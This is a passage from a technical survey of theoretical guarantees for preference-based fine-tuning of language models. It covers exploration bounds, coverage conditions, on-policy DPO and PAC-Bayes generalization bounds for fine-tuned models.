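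$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of reward functions. The table compares how the bounds depend on the reward range, again with $V_{\max}=R_{\max}$ and without constants.

| Reward range | XPO as stated | XPO with the tighter inequality | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 48,000 | 870 | 128 |
| 5 | $4.9\times10^{10}$ | $2.2\times10^{6}$ | 78,125 |
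| 10 | $9.4\times10^{19}$ | $1.9\times10^{11}$ | $10^7$ |

The improvement matters for questions with one correct answer, where the reward gap is already 6.9 if raters choose that answer 99.9% of the time. But SE-POPO's guarantee still depends on the log of the class size, so the requirement for an 8-billion-parameter model remains enormous.

The main theorem also assumes linearity, in that the probability of preferring one response to another must itself be a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. This generally isn't true of Bradley-Terry preferences with linear rewards. An appendix extends the result to general classes by replacing $d$ with a coefficient similar to the eluder dimension, but that coefficient may also depend on the reward range. For logistic models with linear rewards, the standard bound on the eluder dimension contains the squared ratio of the logistic curve's largest slope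 to its smallest, which is about 1,400 for a range of 5. The general version therefore doesn't rule out an exponential factor in the coefficient.

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, 2026) proves a regret bound that holds for general reward classes and avoids the unfavorable dependence on $\kappa$. The bound uses a *locally sensitive* eluder dimension, designed for the shape of the logistic curve. It implies that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. The result still assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a learner that chooses which pairs to compare. Applying it to a language model would require bounding the new dimension for a transformer.

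Chen and colleagues tested a simplified SE-POPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After three rounds, its length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.1, compared with 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for iterative DPO. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, the win rates were much closer, at 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO. The held-out comparison is fairer because they tuned the bonus strength for both exploratory methods, SE-POPO and XPO, using AlpacaEval results.

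In these experiments, all three methods drew both responses from the latest policy, so the comparison tests different bonuses, not the changing opponent that removes the exponential factor. A separate test with DPO is more relevant because it varied the opponent. After three rounds, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a 91.2% win rate over the base model, compared with 89.4% when one response came from the initial model. The experiments also used $\beta = 0.1$, while the theorem requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, which is about 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons.

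### Bounds specific to neural networks

General theorems treat a network as one more class of functions, but a few recent results use more of its structure. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025, not the group behind SE-POPO) bound the error in a reward model's parameters. They criticize bounds like Zhan and colleagues' because nobody can compute the complexity and coverage terms for a real reward model. Their own bound shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and removes the permanent error in Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards.

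This result relies on the assumptions that the class contains the true parameters, that the reward's derivatives are bounded and change smoothly, and that the gradients of the compared reward gaps vary in every direction of parameter space. The gradients from $n$ comparisons can span at most $n$ directions, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs at least 8 billion comparisons to meet the last assumption.

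Even that may not be enough for a transformer. An attention layer multiplies its input by two weight matrices in succession, and doubling the first while halving the second doesn't change any output. The reward has no gradient in that direction, however much data there is, so the condition fails whenever training updates both matrices. The two small matrices in a LoRA adapter have the same property. The theorem is better suited to models whose parameters the data can identify uniquely.

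Wills and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding prediction error instead of parameter error. Their October 2026 theorem for DPO has three separate error terms and requires neither realizability nor Bradley-Terry preferences. But it assumes that the ideal score is smooth, that prompts and responses are points in a bounded space, and that both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution. The theorem gives no explicit number of comparisons because it leaves the network's Rademacher complexity unevaluated, and choosing the network size to suit the dataset remains future work.

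The guarantee contains no measure of exploration because it bounds the loss on new pairs from the same distribution as the training data. A policy could have a low loss on those pairs and still choose poor responses that the data rarely include.

Other work focuses on whether the learned reward ranks responses correctly. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), show that the data requirement depends on two quantities. One is the margin, the reward gap between the responses being ranked, since an estimation error smaller than the gap can't reverse their order. The other is how well the comparisons connect the responses. If no chain of comparisons connects two groups of responses, only the assumed form of the reward can link them. Developers can influence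 both quantities by choosing which pairs to compare, but that choice doesn't change the log class size.

### Which assumptions can developers check?

General theorems replace the table's size and the fixed features with assumptions about the model class, some of which are easier to test than others. Deterministic transitions are easy to verify from how the system generates text. Tests can refute realizability but not confirm it. The held-out test suggested earlier for frozen features can show that a class is too small, but a larger reward model doing no better doesn't show that the class is large enough, because both models may be missing the same thing.

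Developers can measure log-probability ratios on sampled responses, but the theorem requires $V_{\max}$ to bound the ratio for every response and every policy in the class. A sample can show that a proposed $V_{\max}$ is too small, but not that it is large enough.

Developers can also estimate a lower bound on coverability. Suppose they fine-tune ten models in different ways and sample responses from all ten. For each response, they divide the highest probability that any of the models gives it by the average over the ten. The mean of this ratio estimates the coverability of the ten models, which can't exceed that of the full class. For long responses, the mean may well be close to 10, because models with different styles rarely produce the same 200 tokens. With a hundred such models it could be close to 100, so the value of 10 in the calculation above was probably too low.

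Coverability treats two paraphrases as unrelated responses, as a table does. If a class is flexible enough to raise any rare response's probability as far as the ratio limit allows, its coverability reaches about $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$, or 22,000 for $V_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The SEC could be much smaller because it counts errors in the estimated reward, and a model that has learned about one paraphrase may already estimate the other's reward correctly. But the SEC's definition involves the true reward and the worst possible sequence of policies, so developers can't measure it from training runs.

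## How much depends on what the base model can already produce?

Raters can judge only the responses they see, and in most preference training those responses come from the base model or a policy trained from it. If the base model gives a good response to a prompt one time in a million, a developer who draws a million responses has a 63% chance of getting at least one good response, and needs about 4.6 million draws for a 99% chance. XPO avoids much of this sampling by exploring deliberately, but most other guarantees depend on how well the base model covers the responses that training is meant to find.

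The coverage coefficient also depends on the penalty $\beta$. If the rare response's reward is higher than all others by 1 and $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy gives that response 99.8% of the time, so the coefficient is just under a million. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives it only 2.2% of the time, and the coefficient falls to about 21,500. The coefficient can't exceed $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. A small coefficient can therefore mean that the optimal policy rarely gives the good response.

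### Ways to measure coverage

Suppose the base model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of about 0.9, 0.1 and 0.000001, and the target policy gives them 0.099, 0.9 and 0.001.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | Largest ratio to the base model's probability, over every policy in the class | 1,000,000 |
| Single-policy coverage (coverage coefficient) | Largest ratio for the target policy alone | 1,000 |
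| Average ratio | The same ratio, averaged over the target policy's responses | 9.1 |
| Coverage profile at $N=10$ | Share of the target policy's responses with a ratio of at least 10 | 0.1% |

The global measure is so large because it includes a policy that always gives C. For a tabular class over $10^{1000}$ responses, the measure is at least $10^{1000}$, since the base model must give some response a probability of $10^{-1000}$ or less. C affects the average ratio and the profile much less, because it makes up only one in a thousand of the target policy's responses.

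### Why offline DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO on a fixed dataset is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only with global coverage, while a weaker condition is enough for two-stage RLHF.

Suppose the base model produces responses A and B equally often, and a gibberish response C once in a billion times. A dataset of 60,000 comparisons will almost certainly contain only A and B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, so a policy that produces C 90% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B has the same loss as the base model.

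RLHF's reward model has no data on C either, and might overrate it. But RLHF's second stage samples from the policy and penalizes divergence from the base model in those samples. With $\beta=0.1$, giving C 90% of the time incurs a penalty of about 1.8, more than a reward with a range of 1 can offset. If the base model never gives C, a DPO policy can have infinite divergence from it, while RLHF keeps the divergence finite.

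Song and colleagues' weaker condition limits the ratios only for policies within a given KL divergence of the base model. Some limit always exists, but it can be exponentially large. For example, a policy can give one response 10% of the time when the base model gives it once in 220,000 attempts, and the policy's KL divergence from the base model is still only 0.9. If the reward model is wrong about that response, the error comes up 22,000 times as often under the policy as under the base model.

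Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) address this weakness in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds a penalty that grows with the average ratio instead of its logarithm. In the last example, the average ratio is about 2,200, so the new penalty is severe. The method requires only a small change to DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. With a reward range of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy raise a response's probability by a factor of up to 22,000, while using both penalties limits the factor to about 9.

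Their guarantee for a fixed dataset needs only single-policy coverage, measured by the average ratio. It holds for general policy classes but still assumes realizability and Bradley-Terry preferences, and its bound includes the log of the class size and a factor exponential in the reward range. The stronger penalty also limits how much training can raise the probability of a rare good response. At $\beta=0.1$, a response that the base model gives once in a million attempts can rise to at most nine in a million. To make the model give it more often, developers must lower $\beta$, which again exposes the policy to errors about rare responses.

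When responses share parameters, DPO can learn about responses that appear in none of its comparisons. Suppose the reward equals a single feature, which is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. A linear softmax policy can learn the feature's weight from comparisons of A with B alone. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives C 97.8% of the time and B 2.2%. DPO can therefore find the best response without seeing it in any comparison, while B's probability falls from 49.9% to 2.2% even though B wins most of its comparisons. Song and colleagues use this kind of extrapolation to explain why it can be desirable for preferred responses to become less likely. They add that, without function approximation, DPO can mistakenly raise the probability of poor responses instead.

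The same paper proposes HyPO, a hybrid method that uses the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and estimates the KL penalty from the current policy's own samples. It needs no new labels. In the paper's experiments on summarization and general chat, HyPO did better than DPO.

### How new rounds improve coverage

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and collect new comparisons from the current policy in each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows why this helps even without an exploration bonus.

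In the one-in-a-million example, with $\beta=0.05$ and all other responses equally good, a first batch of 20 million pairs contains the good response about 40 times. If raters prefer it in only 26 of those comparisons, slightly fewer than expected, DPO estimates its advantage as 0.62 instead of 1. That estimate is still high enough to raise the response's probability to about 19%. In a second batch of the same size, sampled from the updated model, about 6 million pairs compare it with another response, so the next estimate is far more precise.

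The proof follows the same idea. After each round, the learned weights lie within some distance of the true ones. A smaller distance means better coverage of the target policy, so the next batch reduces the distance further. For linear softmax policies, the numbers of comparisons needed to bring the error in the weights down to $\varepsilon$ are of order

$$\text{offline: }\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: }\max\Big\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big\}.$$

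Here $C$ measures how well the base model's samples cover the feature directions that matter to the target policy, and $R$ is the maximum length of the weight vector. The offline expression is a lower bound for any method that uses only the base model's samples. With $C=10^6$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the offline expression is 100 million and the on-policy one is 4.6 million. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises them to 10 billion and 6.9 million.

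Poor coverage still slows on-policy training in the first round, when the good response is rare, but the slowdown does not recur with each improvement in precision.

These expressions leave out factors that are large in practice. With 4,096 features and rewards of about 1, the full theorem requires at least $5\times10^{10}$ comparisons per round even if $C=1$, up to a logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant. The comparison of rates is more useful than the guarantee.

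Kim and colleagues also analyze a sampler that takes half its pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses chosen to cover every feature direction. It needs only two rounds, and the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the base model's coverage. But choosing the fixed set requires the features of all possible responses to every prompt, which nobody can list for a language model.

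For general classes, the paper gives a full theorem for *reward distillation*, in which the policy learns from differences between a reward model's scores. These scores contain no label noise, so the error shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$ until it reaches the reward model's own error. Kim and colleagues note that their analysis of DPO also extends to general classes. Both results require coverage to improve steadily as the policy approaches the target. Linear softmax classes always meet this condition, but for other classes it is an extra assumption, because a policy can be close to the target on average and still differ greatly on a rare response.

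The main chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback prompts with labels from a reward model. Over three on-policy rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. After three passes of off-policy DPO, the win rate was 41.3%. In a summarization test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, on-policy DPO kept improving, while off-policy DPO leveled off early and then got worse.

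These results agree with the theory, but the on-policy runs also received new labels in every round, while the off-policy summarization run reused the first round's labels five times. A stricter test would give both methods the same number of labels and measure how coverage changes between rounds.

### Few labels can still require many samples

The results so far count only comparisons. Foster and colleagues also count samples from the model. In their framework, a learner can draw responses from the base model or, in a stronger version, from any linear softmax policy it chooses. It learns a response's feature vector only by drawing that response, and it can request rewards only for responses it has drawn.

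The full version of their lower bound, for a reward range of 1, has three terms. Unless the learner labels at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of samples it needs in the worst case is at least a constant times

$$\min\big\{C,\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;e^{\beta^2d/2}\big\},$$

where $C$ is the coverage coefficient the method must handle and $d$ is the number of features. The proof hides one good response that the base model rarely gives. A learner can draw from the base model until the response appears, which takes about $C$ samples. Or it can try different weight vectors until one makes the response likely, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with $d$.

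With 4,096 features, the last two terms can't both exceed $e^8$, or about 3,000, for any $\beta$. Ignoring the constant, the theorem therefore never requires more than about 3,000 samples for a head trained on frozen features. For a linearized 7-billion-parameter model, the third term is too large to affect the bound, which at $\beta=0.05$ is the smaller of $C$ and 22,000.

This lower bound holds without assumptions about which computational problems are hard, but it applies only to learners that get all their candidate responses from the model. A developer who adds an expert's answer or a stronger model's output to the data can supply the hidden response directly.

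Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, shows that good coverage is enough for efficient learning in this setting. It has two phases:

1. The learner draws many pairs of responses from the base model. It asks for rewards only when the difference between a pair's features points in a direction that its labeled data cover poorly. However many pairs it draws, only a limited number can pass this test.
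2. The learner repeatedly fits a reward to its data and samples new responses that the reward favors. It does this by drawing from the base model and rejecting most of the draws. Where the first phase left the reward estimate uncertain, it ignores the estimate, so a large error can't steer the sampling.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{labels: }\frac{R_{\max}^2d^2}{\beta\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\}},\qquad\qquad \text{samples: }C\,\frac{R_{\max}^2}{\beta^2}\,(\text{labels})^2.$$

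The number of labels doesn't depend on coverage, and for small $\varepsilon$ it grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of XPO's $1/\varepsilon^2$. But with 4,096 features, a reward range of 1 and $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$, the expressions give 1.7 billion labels and $2.8\times10^{20}\times C$ samples. The algorithm is efficient in the theoretical sense, but these figures are useless for planning a training run. The finished policy also needs a lot of compute to run, since each response takes about $C$ draws from the base model.

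Working token by token can reduce the dependence on coverage. Suppose the optimal policy doubles the base model's probability of every token in a 200-token response. The ratio for the whole response is $2^{200}$, or about $1.6\times10^{60}$, but for each token it is only 2. The amount of sampling a second algorithm needs is polynomial in the token-level ratio. But this algorithm requires the optimal policy to be linear softmax at every token, which a linear reward for the whole response doesn't guarantee. Foster and colleagues also describe the algorithm's other polynomial factors as much worse than SpannerSampling's.

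### A hardness result whose assumption is false

Online DPO and XPO explore by fitting a policy to a training loss and sampling from it. Foster and colleagues call a method *proper* if it gets every response it labels this way, from a policy in the family. SpannerSampling isn't proper, because it selects which samples to label and ignores uncertain reward estimates.

Their Theorem 4.1 rules out any proper method for linear softmax policies that uses a number of labels polynomial in $d$, $1/\beta$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$ and runs in time polynomial in $d$, $e^{1/\beta}$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$. SpannerSampling meets both limits, so the theorem appeared to show that no modified DPO loss could match it.

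The proof turns exploration into a logic problem. Each informative response represents a clause such as "$x_1$ is true, $x_4$ is false and $x_7$ is true", and a policy's weights represent an assignment of true or false to each variable. The base model nearly always gives an empty response that carries no information. A policy gives the informative responses noticeable probability only if its assignment satisfies a fairly large share of the clauses, so finding a policy that explores well requires finding such an assignment.

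Foster and colleagues show that the puzzle is hard, assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. It states that no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ conditions in time $2^{o(n)}$, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

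The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, and *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gave another, with a proof formalized in the proof checker Lean. Anthropic's algorithm is deterministic, but it also refutes the randomized hypothesis, because a deterministic algorithm is a randomized one that makes no random choices. Theorem 4.1 is still a valid implication, but because its premise is false, it gives no reason to think exploring with a modified DPO loss is hard.

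The conclusion probably holds under a weaker assumption. In the proof, an efficient proper method would find an approximate solution to the puzzle in time $2^{(\log d)^3}$, ignoring constants in the exponent. The remaining steps convert 3-SAT into the puzzle without adding much time, so the method would solve 3-SAT in *quasi-polynomial* time, where the exponent is a power of $\log n$. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ conditions, $(\log_2 n)^3$ is about 8,000, far below a million.

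An algorithm that runs in time $2^{o(n)}$ can be much slower than this, so the conclusion of Theorem 4.1 would also follow from the assumption that no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT in quasi-polynomial time. Foster and colleagues do not state this version, and its assumption is still stronger than P ≠ NP. The refutation shows that a widely used hardness assumption can fail. The result by Kane, Liu and colleagues described earlier assumes only NP ≠ RP, which the refutation doesn't affect.

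The refutation doesn't make XPO easier to run either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Do real base models have coverage?

Coverage depends on the ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the base model's, so it can be adequate for long responses even though any particular 200-token response is extremely unlikely. Suppose a prompt has $10^{57}$ correct responses and the base model gives each a probability of $10^{-60}$, so that it answers correctly once in a thousand attempts on average. A policy that gives only these responses, each equally often, has a ratio of 1,000 for each. For tasks with checkable answers, repeated sampling can therefore measure coverage directly.

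Foster and colleagues cite several studies of this kind as evidence that pretrained models have good coverage on tasks of interest. One of them, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), tested a coding model on real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. For most of the additional issues, a coverage coefficient in the hundreds or less is probably enough. For the other 44%, 250 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a trillion.

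Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study how pretraining produces coverage. They define the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ relative to a distribution $\pi$ as

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=P_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right].$$

This profile is the share of responses from $\pi$ to which the model gives a probability at least $N$ times lower than $\pi$ does, so lower is better. A good profile is provably necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

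Pretraining minimizes *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability the model assigns to real text. Cross-entropy exceeds its lowest possible value by the KL divergence of the data distribution from the model. A low divergence guarantees some coverage, because $\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$. But the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.05 per token, it reaches 10 for a 200-token response, and the bound then guarantees that the model covers 90% of responses only when $N$ is at least about $10^{44}$. For 400 tokens, the bound requires an $N$ of about $10^{87}$.

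Better training on the same data doesn't always remove this growth. Chen and colleagues prove that even a model with one parameter can have a divergence of at least $H/(4n)$ after training on $n$ texts of $H$ tokens each. For 1,000 texts of 10,000 tokens each, this bound is 2.5.

Coverage can be good even when the divergence is infinite. Suppose the data consist of zeros and ones, with a one appearing on average once in a thousand draws. A sample of 500 draws has a 61% chance of containing no ones, in which case the best-fitting model assigns probability 0 to ones. That makes the divergence infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001, because the model fails on one draw in a thousand.

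The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* shows that coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy. Its bound on the coverage profile avoids the dependence on sequence length and improves as $N$ increases. A simple calculation for a finite class shows why length need not matter. Suppose a candidate model makes a share $\varepsilon$ of responses at least $N$ times too unlikely. For $N$ above 4, the chance that it fits $n$ training responses at least as well as the true distribution is at most

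$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt N}\right)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $N=100$, about 4,600 training responses are enough, with 99% probability, to reject every model with poor coverage among a million candidates, whether the responses have ten tokens or ten thousand. Length doesn't matter because a model with poor coverage must give some whole responses far too little probability, so the training data quickly provide evidence against it. A divergence, by contrast, can build up from tiny errors at many tokens.

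Experiments on a graph-reasoning task fit this account. Chen and colleagues trained models on sequences of different lengths. The final divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, while the final coverage profile did not depend on length. Divergence kept improving during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage was a better predictor than divergence of the chance of getting at least one correct answer in $N$ attempts. A checkpoint chosen for coverage also had a higher chance of doing so than the one with the lowest divergence.

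The theorem assumes that the model class contains the data distribution and that training finds the exact best fit. Chen and colleagues also show that maximum likelihood can achieve good coverage even when the class is so misspecified that no model in it has low cross-entropy. For ordinary gradient training, they analyze only models that are linear in fixed features, where the bound again worsens with sequence length unless training normalizes the gradients.

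Good coverage of the pretraining data helps with a new task only if those data contain good responses to it. Developers also generally can't calculate the coverage profile for web text, because they don't know the true probability of each passage. They can avoid this problem by sampling repeatedly from the model when a program can check the answers. There is much less evidence for open-ended requests, where people judge quality by degree.

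### How much of this carries over to networks?

Coverage applies to networks better than most of the tabular theory does, because it is defined only in terms of the probabilities of responses. If a model gives a response with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it in $N$ draws is at most $Np$, whether the model is a table or a transformer. Coverage is decisive for best-of-$N$ sampling because that method doesn't change the model.

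What the base model can already produce matters less for methods that train the model. A network can learn from mediocre responses and raise the probability of a better one that it has never produced, as in the example with a single feature. It can also learn from easier prompts and then solve harder ones. The worst-case proofs rule out this kind of help by assuming that no other response or prompt gives any information about the good response. A low success rate in the base model therefore suggests that training may be slow, but it doesn't prove that training will fail.

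Researchers have proved less about how to use coverage. The guarantees for chi-squared preference optimization and the main theorem on pretraining hold for general classes. SpannerSampling, its token-level version and the two-round sampler rely on linear softmax policies, as does the fully worked-out theorem for on-policy DPO. Foster and colleagues expect their method to extend fairly easily to classes with a bounded eluder dimension, but they are less sure how to handle transformers.

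## Can a guarantee be computed for a real fine-tuned model?

Most of the guarantees so far apply before training and depend on quantities that developers can't measure, such as the coverability of the model class. Another kind of bound applies after training and sets a lower limit on how well one finished model will do on new prompts. In favorable cases, developers can calculate every term in it.

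### Counting the bits in an update

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 80% of its $m$ training prompts correctly. It may be less accurate on new prompts, because training may have fitted quirks of the old ones. If developers had chosen the model before seeing the prompts, the chance that its training accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than $t$ would be at most $e^{-2mt^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. But training used the prompts to choose the model, so a guarantee has to cover every model that training could have chosen.

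This is feasible if the update is short. If developers can write down the change to the base model in $C$ bits, the model is one of at most $2^C$ possibilities. Allowing for all of them gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true accuracy}\;\ge\;\text{training accuracy}-\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $C\log 2$ corresponds to the log class size in the XPO bound, but it depends only on the length of the update, however large the network is. The base model adds no bits, as long as it doesn't depend on the training prompts.

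The formula is a simple case of a *PAC-Bayes bound*. In general, developers fix a prior distribution over models before they see the data, and the penalty grows with the KL divergence from that prior to the distribution they end up with. If they end up with a single model, and the prior gives a $C$-bit update a probability of $2^{-C}$, the divergence is $C\log 2$. The bound holds for all models at once. Developers can therefore use all their data both to train a model and to certify it, as Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) explain in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*

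Researchers first obtained useful bounds of this kind for image classifiers. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) did so by compressing networks after ordinary training, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to pretraining. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reached models with 70 billion parameters. According to that paper, the earlier work had to alter pretraining so much that the models with useful bounds wrote poor text.

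### A bound for reinforcement learning with a checker

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed the first such bounds for billion-parameter language models trained by reinforcement learning. They study tasks in which a program can check each answer. Their Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

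$$\text{true reward}\;\ge\;\text{training reward}-\Delta\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the range of the reward and $n$ is the number of responses sampled for each prompt. The term $2\log C$ is needed because the length of the update is not fixed in advance.

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with many responses each, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\delta=0.05$. The accuracy penalty for a 100-bit update is then about 0.06. For an uncompressed adapter with ten million 16-bit parameters, the penalty is about 74, which makes the guarantee vacuous because accuracy can't fall below 0. The penalty reaches 1 at about 28,800 bits, or 1,800 16-bit parameters.

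Hoeffding's argument needs randomness that doesn't depend on the model, but the distribution of a language model's responses does. Zhu, Alur and Kang solve this with the *Gumbel-max trick*. They divide the token scores by the sampling temperature, add independent Gumbel noise to each, and pick the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its original probability. One can derive the Bradley-Terry model from noisy raters using the same fact. Once the noise is fixed, the response is a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the model, so the counting argument applies.

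A small $C$ is only useful if the model still performs well. The theorem puts no limits on how developers find the update, so they can search with a large adapter and pay only for the small one they keep. The researchers' pipeline takes advantage of this:

1. They train a *teacher* from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA adapter.
2. They train a *student* by *on-policy distillation*. The student writes its own responses, and training moves its probability for each token toward the teacher's.
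3. The student can change only 3,984 numbers, through a kind of adapter called TinyLoRA.
4. They round each of those numbers to one of five values and compress the result.

TinyLoRA comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. It changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a decomposition of $W$, and the $P_i$ are random matrices that can be regenerated from a known seed, so only the numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$ need describing. Zhu, Alur and Kang use 16 such numbers for each of 249 matrices.

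The table shows the length of the compressed update in each domain. The last column applies the formula to the paper's values and includes 2.2 points for estimating training accuracy from a random sample of 4,096 prompts with 64 responses each.

| Domain | Prompts | Update (bits) | Gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
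| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL (writing database queries) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These values match the paper's report that the bounds lie within 6 to 11 points of the student's accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so the bounds show that training improved the model on new prompts. The students keep 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. With an ordinary LoRA adapter on the same base model, the bound is vacuous at every rounding level. Training the TinyLoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowers the bounds by 15% on average.

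The researchers tried ten settings for the number of rounding levels and reported the tightest bound. They added 4 bits to $C$ to account for this choice but didn't adjust the sampling allowance of 2.2 points, which applies only to a model chosen without looking at the sample. Adjusting it for the ten choices would add about 0.6 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### What the bound leaves out

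The guarantee covers the compressed student, so a developer who deploys the more accurate teacher has none. The bound also applies only to new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. When the researchers tested the students on one another's domains, nine of the twelve combinations had a guaranteed accuracy above the base model's. The mathematics student's guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's, but the Text-to-SQL student's on mathematics was 4.0 points below. These cross-domain guarantees require checked answers from the new domain, so they are in effect held-out tests.

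The base model's independence from the sample is harder to establish. The mathematics prompts come from NuminaMath, a public collection from 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026. If its pretraining data included those problems, the base model depends on the sample, and the theorem's conditions fail. A test on other problems from the same collection would have a similar weakness.

The bound doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, either. If training goes badly, both the training accuracy and the bound are low. Even a high bound doesn't show how close the model is to the best possible policy, which the XPO theorem addresses.

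### Human preferences add terms that nobody can compute

Developers can calculate the true reward of any response if they have a checker. In RLHF they have only a reward model's estimate, which may be inaccurate for the policy's own responses.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, include this problem in their bound. They also allow for a common practice in which developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled responses and clip extreme values. The quantity they bound is the difference between the objective measured on $n$ prompts, with $K$ responses each, and the true KL-regularized objective. For a policy fixed in advance and rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

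$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\Big)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{A\,L}}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big]}_{\text{clipping}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's, and $\tau$ is the value at which developers clip it. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data used to train it. If the prompts come from the same distribution and the base model wrote the responses in that data, $A$ is the average ratio from the discussion of coverage. A second theorem adds a PAC-Bayes penalty to the sampling term to cover policies chosen using the data.

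The paper contains no experiments and doesn't evaluate the bound numerically. The sampling term is easy to calculate, and is about 0.06 with 10,000 prompts, 8 responses each, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10$ and $\delta=0.05$. But $L$ compares the reward model with the true reward, which preference comparisons don't reveal, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ is "typically not directly observable".

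The results are discouraging even with a guessed value of $L$. Suppose the reward model's typical error is 0.1. If $A$ is 100, the reward-shift term is 1, which is the whole range of the reward. If training raises the log-probability of each token in a 200-token response by 0.2, then $A$ is about $e^{40}$ and the term is about 49 million. Neither more prompts nor a shorter update reduces the term.

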